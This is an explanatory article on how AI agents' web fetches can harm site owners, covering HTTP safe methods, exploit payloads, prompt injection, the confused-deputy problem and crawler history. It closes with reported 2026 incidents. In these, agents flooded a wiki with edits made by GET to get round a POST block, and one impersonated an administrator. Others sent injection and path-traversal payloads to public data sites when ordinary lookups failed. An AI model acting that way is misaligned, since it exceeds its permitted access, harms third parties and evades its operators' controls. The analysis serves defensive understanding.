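# Training AI agents to treat web fetches as actions that can harm third parties

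## How an AI agent fetches a web page and whom a fetch can harm

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running searches, opening web pages, editing files and sending messages. Opening a web page, one of the most ordinary of these actions, sends a request to someone else's computer, even though it looks like reading. That computer usually responds by finding the page and sending it back. Occasionally the request changes something on the computer, overloads it or attacks it, and the text of the address alone can be enough to do this.

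The people who build agents therefore have to decide what an agent should do when a link carries an attack on the site it points to. It could inspect the link first, strip out the dangerous part, refuse to open it, or open it as asked. Another question is whether a model can learn in training to weigh the harm. The answers depend on how an agent fetches a page.

### One fetch from start to finish

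A *fetch* is a request an agent sends to a web server for the content at an address. The model writes text asking for the fetch, and software called the *fetch tool* sends the request, so the model never connects to the network itself.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, includes an example in which a user gives Claude the address of an article and asks for an analysis. Claude decides that it needs the page and writes a tool call, a short structured message containing the tool's name and the address. Anthropic's software retrieves the page and adds its text, title and retrieval time to the conversation. Claude then reads the text and writes an answer. Claude also fetches a page when asked to summarize the article at a given address, but it answers a general question about good software design without fetching anything.

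The model does not see what happens between its tool call and the returned text. The tool contacts the server and sends a request in HTTP, the protocol of the web. A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, gives a two-line example of a common request. The first line contains the word GET, which is defined as a request only to read, followed by `/feed?q=foo&limit=10&sort=-published`. The second line names the computer that should receive the request, `example.org`.

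The site determines what happens after it receives a request. According to the IETF (2005) standard for web addresses, a typical server splits the address into parts and passes them to the programs that handle the site's requests. Those programs might read a file, search a database or call another service before the server sends back a page. The model has access only to its request and the returned page, so it can only guess what the site's programs did in between.

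The number of requests can differ from the number of tool calls. Anthropic's tool keeps copies of pages, so some calls may never reach the site. One call can also lead to several requests, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives these redirects as a reason not to judge a link by the first site it points to.

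### What the parts of an address do

Put together, the specimen request corresponds to the address `example.org/feed?q=foo&limit=10&sort=-published`. Engineers call such an address a URL, and three of its parts matter here.

| Part | In the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Host | `example.org` | Names the server |
| Path | `/feed` | Points to something on that server |
| Query parameters | `q=foo`, `limit=10`, `sort=-published` | Pass further values to the site's programs |

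This address probably searches a feed for the word "foo" and requests ten results in order of publication, but nothing guarantees it. Mozilla's beginner guide *What is a URL?* explains that a server can use the parameters to do extra things before it returns the page. Each server has its own rules for parameters, and the only reliable way to learn them is to ask the owner, which an agent can't do in the middle of a task.

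The address in the tool call may also look different from the values that the site's programs use, because some characters are sent as codes. In one of the IETF's examples, a file named "Laguna Beach" becomes `Laguna%20Beach` in its address, and the server turns the `%20` back into a space. Anyone who inspects a link has to consider how the server will decode it.

The HTTP standard that the IETF published in June 2022 has a section on how a server can end up treating a parameter as a command. Sites often use parameters to select entries in a database, which receives its commands as text in a query language. The site's program writes a command along the lines of "find every item whose title contains", adds the visitor's search term and sends the result to the database. To do this safely, the program must first make sure that the database will treat the search term purely as a value. If the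 program inserts the term unchanged and it contains phrases of the query language, the database cannot distinguish the visitor's text from the programmer's and may execute the visitor's text as well.

The site is at fault here. The IETF describes this kind of flaw as "extremely common, in spite of being easy to prevent", and advises programmers to compare parameters with a fixed list of values, or to filter or encode them. Injection still has its own category in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of web application security risks, according to MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A05:2025*. An agent that opens thousands of addresses is likely to reach some sites with such flaws.

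### Exploit payloads

An *exploit payload* is text placed in a web address to make a flawed site do something its owner did not intend. Three classes are common. Database injection puts query-language text where a plain value belongs, so that the database reveals, alters or deletes records. Path traversal uses names with a special meaning to the server's file system to reach files outside the site's public folders, such as its configuration or source code. Script injection, also called cross-site scripting, puts program code into a link so that the site includes the code in its page and a visitor's browser runs it.

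Of these attacks, database injection and path traversal take effect on the server when the request arrives, whatever software sent it and whatever the model does with the reply. Script injection usually needs a browser to run the script. Anthropic's tool does not support pages built dynamically with JavaScript, so a script returned to it should arrive as text and not run. The site may still be at risk, though. The IETF warns that text from a request can also do damage later, when another program processes it from a log file or a monitoring tool.

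This risk predates AI. The 2005 standard already warned that a seemingly harmless attempt to retrieve something can trigger a damaging operation on a remote server. Its example is a link that makes ordinary web software contact a mail server, which then sends an unintended message without the knowledge of the person who opened the link.

A fetch can also do harm even if it carries no payload. Some sites change a record when a visitor opens an ordinary link, and too many requests can overload any site. Anthropic's tool lets developers cap the number of fetches in a request but sets no cap by default. In what follows, a *side effect* is any change or burden that a request causes beyond returning the page, whether or not anyone intended it.

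### A stranger's request and a customer's request

How much a fetch can do depends heavily on which user, if any, the site identifies as making the request. A simple fetch tool makes its request without being logged in, and only retrieves the text at one address.

An agent that drives a full browser works in a loop. According to *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026), it observes the page through the underlying code or a screenshot, reasons about its progress on the task, and then clicks, searches or fills in a form before looking at the page again. Some of these agents are add-ons to an existing browser, such as Claude for Chrome. Others have their own browser engine, and still others run in the provider's data center. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that in the Atlas browser's agent mode, the agent clicks and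 types inside the user's own browser, with access to the user's data.

When an agent opens a page in a browser, the browser also requests the images, scripts and other files that the page names, so one address chosen by the model may lead the browser to contact dozens. Cookies, the small pieces of data by which a site recognizes a logged-in visitor, have a larger effect on the site. The security firm Trail of Bits tested several browsers with built-in agents and reported in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that they automatically reuse the user's cookies for the agent's requests. The site therefore treats the agent as the user. A link that shows only a login form to a stranger might change a setting or cancel an order when an agent opens it in a logged-in customer's browser.

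Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in an isolated browser that has no access to the user's sessions. The firm acknowledges that this makes the agent less convenient, because it can't use the user's accounts unless the user logs in again. Isolation also does little to protect a site with a vulnerability in its database code, since many such vulnerabilities can be exploited without logging in.

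### Who may be harmed

Most writing on the subject is about harm to the **user**. An address carries information to the site that receives it, and sites commonly log the addresses people request. OpenAI describes how a malicious page can get an agent to load an address containing the user's private data, which the attacker then reads in the site's logs. Trail of Bits built a page containing a login link and asked an agent to summarize the page. The agent opened the link and silently logged the user into an account that the testers controlled, where a real user might then have entered private information.

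A fetch can also harm the **operator**, the person or organization running the agent. If the fetch tool runs on a machine inside a company network, an address can point to internal services that outsiders cannot reach. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* describes the general form of this attack, server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker tricks a server into making requests for them.

A **third party** is anyone affected by a fetch who is neither the user nor the operator, especially the owner of the site that receives it. Suppose an agent opens a link containing a database injection payload and the site loses its customer records. The user and the operator lose nothing. The site's owner has no contract with either of them, may never have heard of the agent, and will find the operator's IP address in the logs instead of the attacker's.

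This last victim gets less attention because users and operators are the people who buy agents and complain about them. The four classes of violation in Trail of Bits' analysis all concern data that passes into or out of the user's conversation, and OpenAI's post offers protection only against the quiet leak of a user's data through a URL. A link that would wipe a stranger's database may contain none of the user's secrets, in which case a check for leaked secrets would not stop it.

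### Where the address came from

A URL can come from the user (*user-supplied*), from a page the agent is reading (*page-supplied*), or from the agent itself when it writes or alters one (*agent-composed*). Page-supplied URLs carry a further danger of *prompt injection*, which is the use of instructions hidden in content an agent reads, meant to make it act against its user's wishes.

Prompt injection works because many applications give the model the developer's instructions and the text of strangers' pages as one stream of ordinary language, with no reliable boundary between them. A website has a similar flaw when it pastes a search term directly into a database command. An exploit payload attacks the site that receives the request, whereas prompt injection attacks the agent. An attacker can combine the two by hiding an instruction on one site that tells the agent to open a link carrying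 an exploit payload to another.

Hidden instructions are already on the web, but they are rare. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses, added results from two services that scan the internet, and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. They looked for known phrases, so they will have missed less familiar wording. Few of the instructions worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received a page as plain text, and fell to roughly 1% or less when the page kept its structure. In the main part of the sample, site operators rather than intruders had planted about four fifths of the injections. The aims across the whole collection included detecting bots and keeping AI systems away from content, so many site owners already regard agents as a nuisance.

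An example shows why the origin of an address matters. Three agents each find the same address, and its query contains what looks like a database injection payload.

The first agent's user pastes in an address and asks what the page says. The agent knows the user wants that address opened and can read the whole string, but it doesn't know who wrote it. The user might own the site and be testing it, might have copied the link from a forum without reading it, or might want the agent to carry out an attack for them. An earlier mention of a security test would be evidence that the user is testing the site, though anyone can type such a remark.

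Another agent is comparing printers, and a review page offers "full specifications" behind the same link. The user has never seen this address and asked only about printers. The database commands in the link don't help with that, so the agent has good reason to think that opening it isn't part of what the user wanted. The agent cannot tell whether the reviewer is malicious or somebody else slipped the link into a comment.

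The last agent is looking for an old record in a public archive. The search page returns an error, so the agent rewrites the parameter, adding query-language text in the hope of a fuller answer. Because it added the text itself, rather than following a disguised link someone gave it, it knows why the text is there. But it doesn't have the archive's permission, and it can't be certain what the server will do.

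Real cases don't always fit these distinctions. Trail of Bits planted instructions in a document that told an agent to build a web address from the user's name and open it. The agent composed the address, but the purpose came from the document.

Anthropic's tool fetches only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in the user's messages or in the results of earlier searches, fetches and certain other tools. It rejects addresses that Claude makes up, which Anthropic explains by the risk to the user's data. The programmer Willison (2025), who read the documentation when the tool was new, was disappointed that it did not limit fetches to addresses from the user's own prompts. Anthropic's rule would block the archive agent's rewritten address but allow the link on the printer page.

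## What the web standard means by a safe request

Almost every fetch described so far is a GET, which engineers call a *safe method*. The term means only that the sender is asking to read something. Such a request can still damage a site, so an agent that sends only safe requests still has to weigh possible harm.

### Safe, idempotent and harmless

Every HTTP request starts with a method, a word such as GET or POST that indicates the request's purpose. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the IETF standard also called RFC 9110, defines a method as safe if its meaning is "essentially read-only". The client, the program sending the request, does not ask for or expect any change on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method is also not expected to cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden.

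A safe request can still have side effects, and Fielding gives two examples. Most servers write every request to a log, and a full log can bring the server down. Clicking on an advertisement usually charges the advertiser. These requests still count as safe because the client asked only for a page.

Fielding (2002) had explained the idea twenty years earlier on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, when Graham Klyne asked for a proper definition. Fielding cited the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who treated safety as relative because any system with an element of risk would otherwise count as unsafe. He wrote that HTTP requires the meaning of a GET to be safe, not its results. If someone loses property, including money, as a result of a GET, he held the site's implementation at fault and not the user.

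A related term is *idempotent*. A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect as sending it once. DELETE is not safe, but it is idempotent, because deleting a record twice has the same result as deleting it once. Idempotence lets software retry a request when the connection drops before the reply arrives. The definition covers only the intended effect. GET is idempotent, but a server that receives ten thousand identical GET requests still has to answer each one.

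| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | The current content at an address | Yes | Yes |
| HEAD | Information about that content, without the content | Yes | Yes |
| POST | Processing of the data sent with the request | No | No |
| PUT | Replacement of the content at an address | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Removal of the content at an address | No | Yes |

Whether a request is *harmless* depends on what a particular server does with it. A GET can wipe a badly built site, while some sites use POST only to run searches, so that private search terms stay out of the address. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (IETF, 2025) describes a safe method for this purpose, which carries the search terms in the request body. Anyone who inspected only the address of a QUERY request would miss anything the sender put in the body.

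### From "the user" to "the client"

The standard also contains a sentence about who is accountable for side effects, and its wording has changed. The 1997 version, RFC 2068, appears in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*. It states that programmers should remember that their software represents the user, who should be aware of any action that may have unexpected significance "to themselves or others". A server may still produce side effects in response to a GET, but under this version the user cannot be held accountable for them because the user did not request them.

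The next version, RFC 2616, kept the word "user", which appears in the passage that the programmer Ian Bicking quoted in a 2005 dispute about prefetching. By October 2012, a working draft edited by Fielding used "client" instead. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014), published as RFC 7231, kept "client", as does RFC 9110.

A user is normally a person, while a client is a program that connects to a server. Fielding's examples of programs that start requests include web-crawling robots, household appliances and light bulbs. In 1997 the sentence excused a person who had clicked a link without knowing what would follow, but since 2014 it has excused a program, which nobody could have held accountable anyway. The natural reading also excuses whoever runs the program, but that is an inference from the wording.

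One word is limited evidence, because the editors may only have been tidying the text. The next part of RFC 9110, on idempotent methods, still applies the property to what "the user" requested. Elsewhere, RFC 9110 also recommends that a robot send an email address with its requests, so that a site can contact "the person responsible for running the robot" about problems such as excessive, unwanted or invalid requests.

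An IETF standard divides the work of preventing harm among the people who write web software. It is not a law, so a court might assign blame differently.

### What site owners must do, and why

The site has to do most of that work. Content-editing software often puts an action such as "delete" into a query parameter, so that opening the address performs the action. Fielding makes the owner responsible for such designs and says that the owner *must* disable an unsafe action for requests that use a safe method. The 2012 draft gave this duty to "the resource", meaning the thing at the address. The editors moved it to "the resource owner" in the 2014 standard, and in the same years they gave the excuse to a program.

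The rule exists so that crawlers and prefetching can work "without fear of causing harm". A crawler is a program that follows links to collect pages, usually for a search engine. Prefetching means loading a page before the user clicks on its link, so that it appears sooner. Neither would be practical if the software had to find out what requesting each address would do. The site's owner is in a much better position to know this, and one rule for owners means that visitors don't have to check.

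Kyle Rose suggested in a 2017 mailing-list message that, under the standard, the client has to judge by itself whether a request is safe, presumably because it can't know what the server is doing. The server "knows (or could know)" the effects. On this reading, the client is excused because it doesn't know the effects, which becomes important when the client is an AI agent that can read.

Another reason for the rule is that distinguishing safe from unsafe methods lets software restrict the automatic use of unsafe ones while it handles untrusted content. A browser agent could, for example, open links freely but ask the user before it submits a form. This protects a site only if its owner has made sure that GET requests can't trigger dangerous actions.

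### The argument that the fetcher is never responsible

Put together, these rules suggest an argument that would excuse almost any fetch:

1. GET is by definition a request to read.
2. A client that sends a GET therefore requests nothing except reading.
3. Nobody is accountable for a side effect they did not request.
4. The site's owner has a duty to make sure that a GET causes no harmful change.
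5. So if a GET does harm, the owner is responsible and the fetcher is not.

GET means "read", but the method alone doesn't determine what a request means. Fielding calls the method the *primary* source of a request's meaning, which leaves room for others, such as the address. An attacker who puts a database injection payload in the address of a GET has still sent a GET. If sending a GET meant only requesting a page, the attacker would not be responsible for the injection under the standard, even though the standard contains warnings to site owners about such attackers.

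The claim about unrequested side effects is also too broad. People are often held responsible for harm that they foresaw, or should have foreseen, even if they intended something else, as when a driver speeds past a school and causes an accident. The claim omits part of the standard's definition, which also requires that the client *expect* no change and that the use be reasonable.

The owner does have a duty, but that doesn't show that the fetcher has none. If a shopkeeper carelessly leaves the till open, whoever empties it is still a thief. The argument depends on the false premise that only one party can be at fault for a given loss.

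### Three cases

The argument holds only to the extent that the client really "did not request" the harm. These cases are simplified, but such questions became practical in 2026, when agents sent requests to the Department of Education and to a wiki that accepted edits by GET.

Suppose a site deletes a record whenever someone opens a certain link, and the link is a meaningless number in a list of other links. A client that opens it has no reason to expect a deletion, and the site's owner has broken an explicit rule of the standard. The standard is meant to excuse the client in cases like this.

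Now suppose the link is labelled "delete this record" and an agent opens it because it wants the record gone. The site owner has broken the same rule and the agent has sent the same bytes, but this time the agent did request the deletion, by the only means the site offered. The difference lies entirely in what the agent understood and why it acted, so it can't be detected from the request method.

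**Some addresses serve only to attack the site.** A client that requests an address containing database commands is asking for more than a page, because those commands have no function in the address unless a database executes them. One could argue that an address is just a name, and that the server alone is responsible for what it does with the name. Fielding does write that only the server needs to know how its addresses correspond to its programs, but this describes ordinary links much better than it describes links that contain database commands.

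Whoever wrote the commands requested their effect in any ordinary sense of the word. A client that passes them along did not write them, but it may still fail the other half of the definition, which is that the client expects no change on the server. If it recognizes the payload, it can at most claim to be uncertain whether the server will change, since it doesn't know whether this site has the flaw.

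Some payloads do harm without changing anything on the server. A request that uses path traversal to copy a configuration file is literally read-only, but it exposes a secret. Because nothing changed, the standard can exclude this request only through its condition about *reasonable* use.

A site that deletes records on a GET works as its programmers designed it, but an injection flaw gives a site a capability that nobody meant to build and that the owner may not know about. The owner should have prevented the flaw, but it is harder to argue that they invited the result.

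Suppose a client sends a harmless request for a public page 200,000 times to a site with no flaws. Spread evenly over a day, that is about 2.3 requests per second, which would hardly affect a large site. Sent within an hour, it is about 56 per second, and each request might start a slow database search on a small organization's only server.

The client did not request an outage, but it did request every page, and the standard's assurance that a safe method will impose no "unusual burden" covers only reasonable use. In this case, the sender can count the requests, while the owner can't know in advance how many are coming. An IETF draft on good practice for crawlers accordingly places the duty on the sender. Under the draft, crawlers should limit their speed to avoid overloading servers, avoid sending several requests for the same thing at once, and not return too often.

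With agents, the operator may be the only one who can count the total requests. If 1,000 agents send 200 requests each, the site receives 200,000, but no agent has seen more than 200 of them.

### What happened with crawlers and prefetching

Automated software has caused each of the first two kinds of harm before, and the people involved disagreed about the blame.

In May 2005 web developers noticed that Google Web Accelerator, a new program for speeding up browsing, was opening links before its users clicked on them. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, reported that it did so even inside password-protected applications. It could in effect click every "delete this" link on a page, bypassing the prompts developers had added to make people reconsider. According to eWeek, the software company 37signals blocked the program after finding that it triggered links with critical functions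 such as deleting accounts. A few users of its products Basecamp and Backpack complained that their accounts had disappeared.

In *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, David Heinemeier Hansson, who worked on both products, compared the program to a faulty car. Others replied that the sites had broken the rules by deleting things on a GET. Willison pointed out that the rules were less strict than that. Under RFC 2616, GET "SHOULD NOT" take an action other than retrieval, and in IETF usage that phrase allows valid exceptions. In *Breaking the Web We Have*, Bicking complained that some people paid too much attention to HTTP and too little to the web as it existed. He noted that Mozilla's prefetching was strictly opt-in.

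Both sides made concessions. eWeek reported that Google planned to tell the owners of affected sites to correct their settings and to work on a solution in its own program. A day after demanding a recall, DHH accepted that POST was a better way to change data than GET, and said Backpack had already switched. He still thought developers had had reasons for using GET, because people work around specifications that don't let them do what they need.

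The 2014 standard closed the gap that Willison found by requiring owners to disable such actions. But the dispute shows that relying on this duty when many sites have not met it can harm users who broke no rule, such as those who lost their accounts.

The Accelerator could do this damage because it acted inside its users' logged-in sessions. An ordinary search crawler is not logged in, so it would probably never have seen those links. In this respect, an agent working in a logged-in browser is more like the Accelerator than a crawler.

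**Search crawlers have caused a different problem by carrying attacks to other people's sites.** In November 2013 the security firm Sucuri found that Googlebot, Google's search crawler, was sending database injection payloads to a client's website. According to Sucuri's Daniel Cid, quoted in Dark Reading, the crawler was reading another site whose pages linked to the client's site, with the payloads already in the link addresses. Googlebot delivered the attack by following those links as it follows any others.

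Googlebot gave the attacker cover because, as Paganini (2013) observed in *Google Bot activity abused doing SQL Injection Attacks*, administrators are unwilling to block traffic from a popular search engine. An owner who does block the crawler may keep the site out of search results.

Google's advertising crawler could repeat an attack without any planted link. *Bots Command & Conquer*, by eromang, a researcher who ran decoy servers, describes how the crawler fetched pages containing Google's advertising code after a visitor had opened them. If the address the visitor opened contained a payload, the crawler sent the same payload again.

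The problem persisted in 2018, when the security company F5 reported that Googlebot had delivered requests that were part of CroniX, a campaign to install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's servers. The requests exploited a flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications.

It makes sense to blame the people who planted the links. Googlebot opened an address only because a page linked to it, and it did not interpret the payload. Google could have programmed it to look for common attack patterns, so the company is harder to excuse than the crawler, particularly after the first public report. But nobody could plausibly claim that Google requested the effects.

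### What changes when the fetcher can read

Much of this carries over to AI agents. Like Googlebot, an agent can't see a site's code. Site owners still have to keep dangerous actions away from GET, and people still want software that can read the web without asking permission for every page. A later version of the IETF crawler draft defines crawlers to include automated clients that retrieve material across sites "without direct human initiation of individual requests", so an agent is often a crawler itself. An agent that follows links by itself while comparing printers fits this definition, but one that opens a single address from its user does not.

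But an agent can read the address before sending it. Language models are trained on a great deal of code, and a capable one can often recognize database commands in a query parameter. A simple filter can recognize some of them too, but it lacks the reason for the request, which an agent such as the one comparing printers has. The 2013 crawler had no comparable information.

This weakens the excuse to the extent that it rests on ignorance. The excuse does not apply at all to the archive agent in the earlier example, which wrote the database commands itself and so both requested and expected an effect beyond ordinary reading.

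A defender of the agent could point out that, technically, the "client" in the standard is the fetch tool, which makes the connection without understanding the request. The model is then in the position of the 1997 "user", who chooses an address and leaves the rest to software. But if the two are judged separately, neither one both understands the request and sends it. Since one operator runs both, it makes more sense to judge them together and hold the operator responsible.

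Holding agents to a stricter standard than crawlers has a drawback. If agents were responsible for every payload they might have recognized, cautious operators would make them avoid any unusual address, including an innocent search for an article about database commands. The web would lose some of the convenience that the rule about safe methods was meant to protect. A narrower rule would hold an agent responsible only if it wrote the harmful text itself or recognized it before sending the request. An agent that missed a well-disguised payload would then be excused, much as Googlebot is.

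The narrower rule's weakness is that an operator could keep the excuse by choosing a model that never examines addresses. So the rule probably also needs to require operators to take reasonable care to notice common attacks. Reasonable care is a matter of degree, and the HTTP standard was never written to settle it. Losing the excuse also does not determine whether the agent should refuse the link, clean it or ask the user about it.

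An agent also can't tell from an address everything that opening it will do. According to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, Google's crawlers sometimes send PUT and DELETE requests because scripts on the pages they open initiate them. PUT, DELETE and three other less common methods together make up less than 1.5% of the crawlers' requests. An agent that uses a full browser may likewise open a page with a GET request, after which the page's scripts send requests that use other methods.

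### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) took the name from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would save debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics for the company, so the company had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the billing file. A user who was not allowed to change the billing file named it as the place to save the debugging information. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing file.

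Hardy asks who was to blame and considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to save files elsewhere. It could reject the billing file's name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Filtering links by their text has similar problems.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having some authority from the user and some from the company, with no way to indicate which it was using. He proposed using *capabilities*, tokens that each identify a resource and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold the company's token for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging file. A user without a token for the billing records could not direct the compiler to them.

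The comparison fits an agent in a logged-in browser very well, because a malicious page can supply a link that the agent opens with the authority of the user's cookies. Rajani, Garg and Rezk list cross-site request forgery, the ordinary-browser version of this attack, as a standard example in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. The comparison also fits server-side request forgery, because the fetch tool's authority comes from its place inside a company's network.

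Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies Hardy's remedy to agents. The security company argues that an agent connected to email, files and a command line accumulates authority from all of them, so an instruction hidden in an email can set off a command. It proposes giving the agent narrow permissions for each task and ending them when the task ends.

Such permissions would help, but Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities can't prevent every confused deputy attack, because an attacker can sometimes influence which target the deputy chooses without naming it. They also showed that tracking *provenance*, or where data came from and what influenced it, can prevent these attacks. Dividing URLs into user-supplied, page-supplied and agent-composed is a crude form of provenance tracking. It would misclassify the address in Trail of Bits' example as agent-composed, even though a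 document induced the agent to build it.

The comparison fits less well when an agent delivers an exploit payload to a public website. The attacker could have sent the same request directly, because the site accepts requests from anyone. Using the agent hides the attacker behind the operator's name and network address, which may also get past a block. Removing the agent's special permissions would not protect the site, since the agent needed none to reach it.

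An agent that composes an attack for its own convenience is also not a confused deputy. Tymshare's compiler wrote to a file that a user had chosen, but nobody tricked the archive agent into choosing its target or writing the commands.

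## Harm that AI agents' requests did to websites in 2026

In a series of incidents between May and July 2026, AI agents wrote most of the harmful requests themselves, usually while trying to look up a statistic. Googlebot, by contrast, had delivered attacks that other people had written into links. Some of the agents' requests had no visible effect. Others filled a volunteer wiki with thousands of unwanted pages or gave an agent access to private files on a government server.

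Most of what outsiders know comes from researchers who found traces of agents in public logs, and from statements by OpenAI and the owners of the affected sites. Outsiders can often tell exactly what a site received, but they are less sure who sent it and can only guess why.

### A wiki that accepted edits by GET

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for software developers. By 2026 it was about 25 years old and almost abandoned, with 20 edits in the previous decade, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers made the incident public in that report on 4 September. One man, Helmut Leitner, hosts the wiki in Graz, Austria, as Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, although the press called it a German website.

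OpenAI wanted a group of agents to read the web for a research task without writing to it, so it allowed them to send GET requests and blocked POST requests to almost every site. This works only if GET requests don't change data on a site, as the HTTP standard requires. DseWiki runs on very old software that doesn't check which method a request uses, so it saved edits that arrived by GET. In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) called the company's assumption that a GET can't change data "quite naïve".

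Each agent's task was to answer a series of questions, usually five, about statistics such as wages in successive states or countries, and had nothing to do with hacking. The agent had about 15 minutes for the first question and around a minute for each later one, although Cornelißen found limits as short as 13 seconds. TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* explains that many agents worked through the same list in the same order at different speeds, so an agent that was ahead could post answers for those behind it. One agent posted a figure for Nevada, and 20 minutes later another agent received the same question and answered it instantly.

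The agents left test edits on other public wikis from 11 May and reached DseWiki on 24 May, where they first posted lists of useful links. A volunteer moderator noticed the edits on 2 June and cleaned them up. Activity increased sharply on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week.

Other published totals differ because they count different things. The researchers' figure of about 18,000 posts covers six wikis over more than seven weeks. Their published data contain 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DseWiki, while Reuters reported more than 15,000 on DseWiki alone. The wikis did not keep a copy of every short edit, which may explain part of the gap.

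The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening, at most about 100 a day, while the agents were creating about 400 a day. Some agents responded to the deletions by making spare copies. He also restored the front page nine times after agents had replaced it with lists of links, and he spent another five weeks cleaning up after the main activity stopped on 22 June. Cornelißen counted about 4,584 pages created by agents, compared with the wiki's own 2,640, which people had built up since 2001. On 4 September Leitner announced that contributors would need a password from him, which ended 25 years of open editing.

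The harm came from the edits as a whole and the work they created for one person. No individual edit did much damage, and an agent that looked only at its own request might have seen one short note on a disused website. But the agents did request these edits, so the standard's exception for unrequested side effects doesn't cover them. TNW reports that some agents also probed the wiki for script injection flaws, apparently without success, and registered an account that impersonated an administrator.

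OpenAI was clearly responsible for these agents. They described themselves as OpenAI's, the wiki received visits from network addresses linked to the company on 21 June, and the edits almost stopped the next day. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The day before, Reuters had reported, in a passage that Willison quotes, that company officials had known about it for weeks and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

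### Edits and heavy traffic elsewhere

The same agents also affected other sites, but to a smaller extent. Fortune (2026) reported that they made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested the address of a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. In doing so, they put their queries for FBI crime data, along with one person's access key, into a log that the university displayed publicly. An access key works much like a password, so its owner was also a third party, despite having no connection with the university's site.

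The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, then searched its records for activity by OpenAI's agents and published its findings on 5 October. It found unapproved edits, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool it hosts for volunteers, and a lot of traffic. Almost all the edits were tests on pages that ordinary readers don't see, but a few were "potentially malicious" changes involving a citation tool, as Greig (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation*. Wikimedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves them, but nobody had done this for these agents.

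According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), the agents sent millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and ran hundreds of thousands of searches on the Wikidata Query Service, a public tool for searching Wikimedia's database of facts. In May, that service had a partial outage in which half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. Researchers, librarians and software developers rely on the service, so the agents may have harmed many people besides the site's owner.

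This would be the clearest example so far of agents harming a site just by reading too much of it, but the evidence linking them to the outage is weak. Wikimedia said only that the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to it. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes Wikimedia as saying that it "believes" OpenAI ran the agents. Wikimedia found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

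### Failed attacks on public data sites

In September 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published two reports of agents sending exploit payloads to sites that offer public data. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described attempts on three sites. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described attempts on two more.

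| Site | Dates in 2026 | Attack requests found | Evidence that the agents were OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | A small number | No direct link established |
| Data USA, a site for US public statistics | 28 May | A small number | Targets, tactics and timing match the wiki agents |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | 13 of 899 requests | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution |
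| US Department of Education | 17 June | One among more than 200,000 requests | More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai" |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | A small number | Targets, tactics and timing match the wiki agents |

The agents at the New Mexico library tried database injection and path traversal, among other methods. Cable and colleagues concluded that, in the first three cases Transluce reported, the agents turned to attacks after ordinary ways of getting the data failed. The agents appear to have been doing simple research. In Canada, for example, the requests concerned divorce records from 1905 to 1911.

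None of the five attempts appears to have worked. The Canadian government confirmed that nobody had compromised its systems, according to The News International's *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hacks* (2026). For the others, the evidence comes mainly from public records from urlquery.net, which checks web addresses for security threats, and Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Those records are incomplete, so Cable and colleagues could not rule out that an attack had succeeded without appearing in them.

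The two sets of records also contain much more behaviour that falls short of hacking. Cable and colleagues found agents probing sites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states, often using the sites in unintended ways and sometimes breaking their explicit usage policies. They found no case in these data of an agent obtaining information that wasn't already public, though a site owner might still object to the probing.

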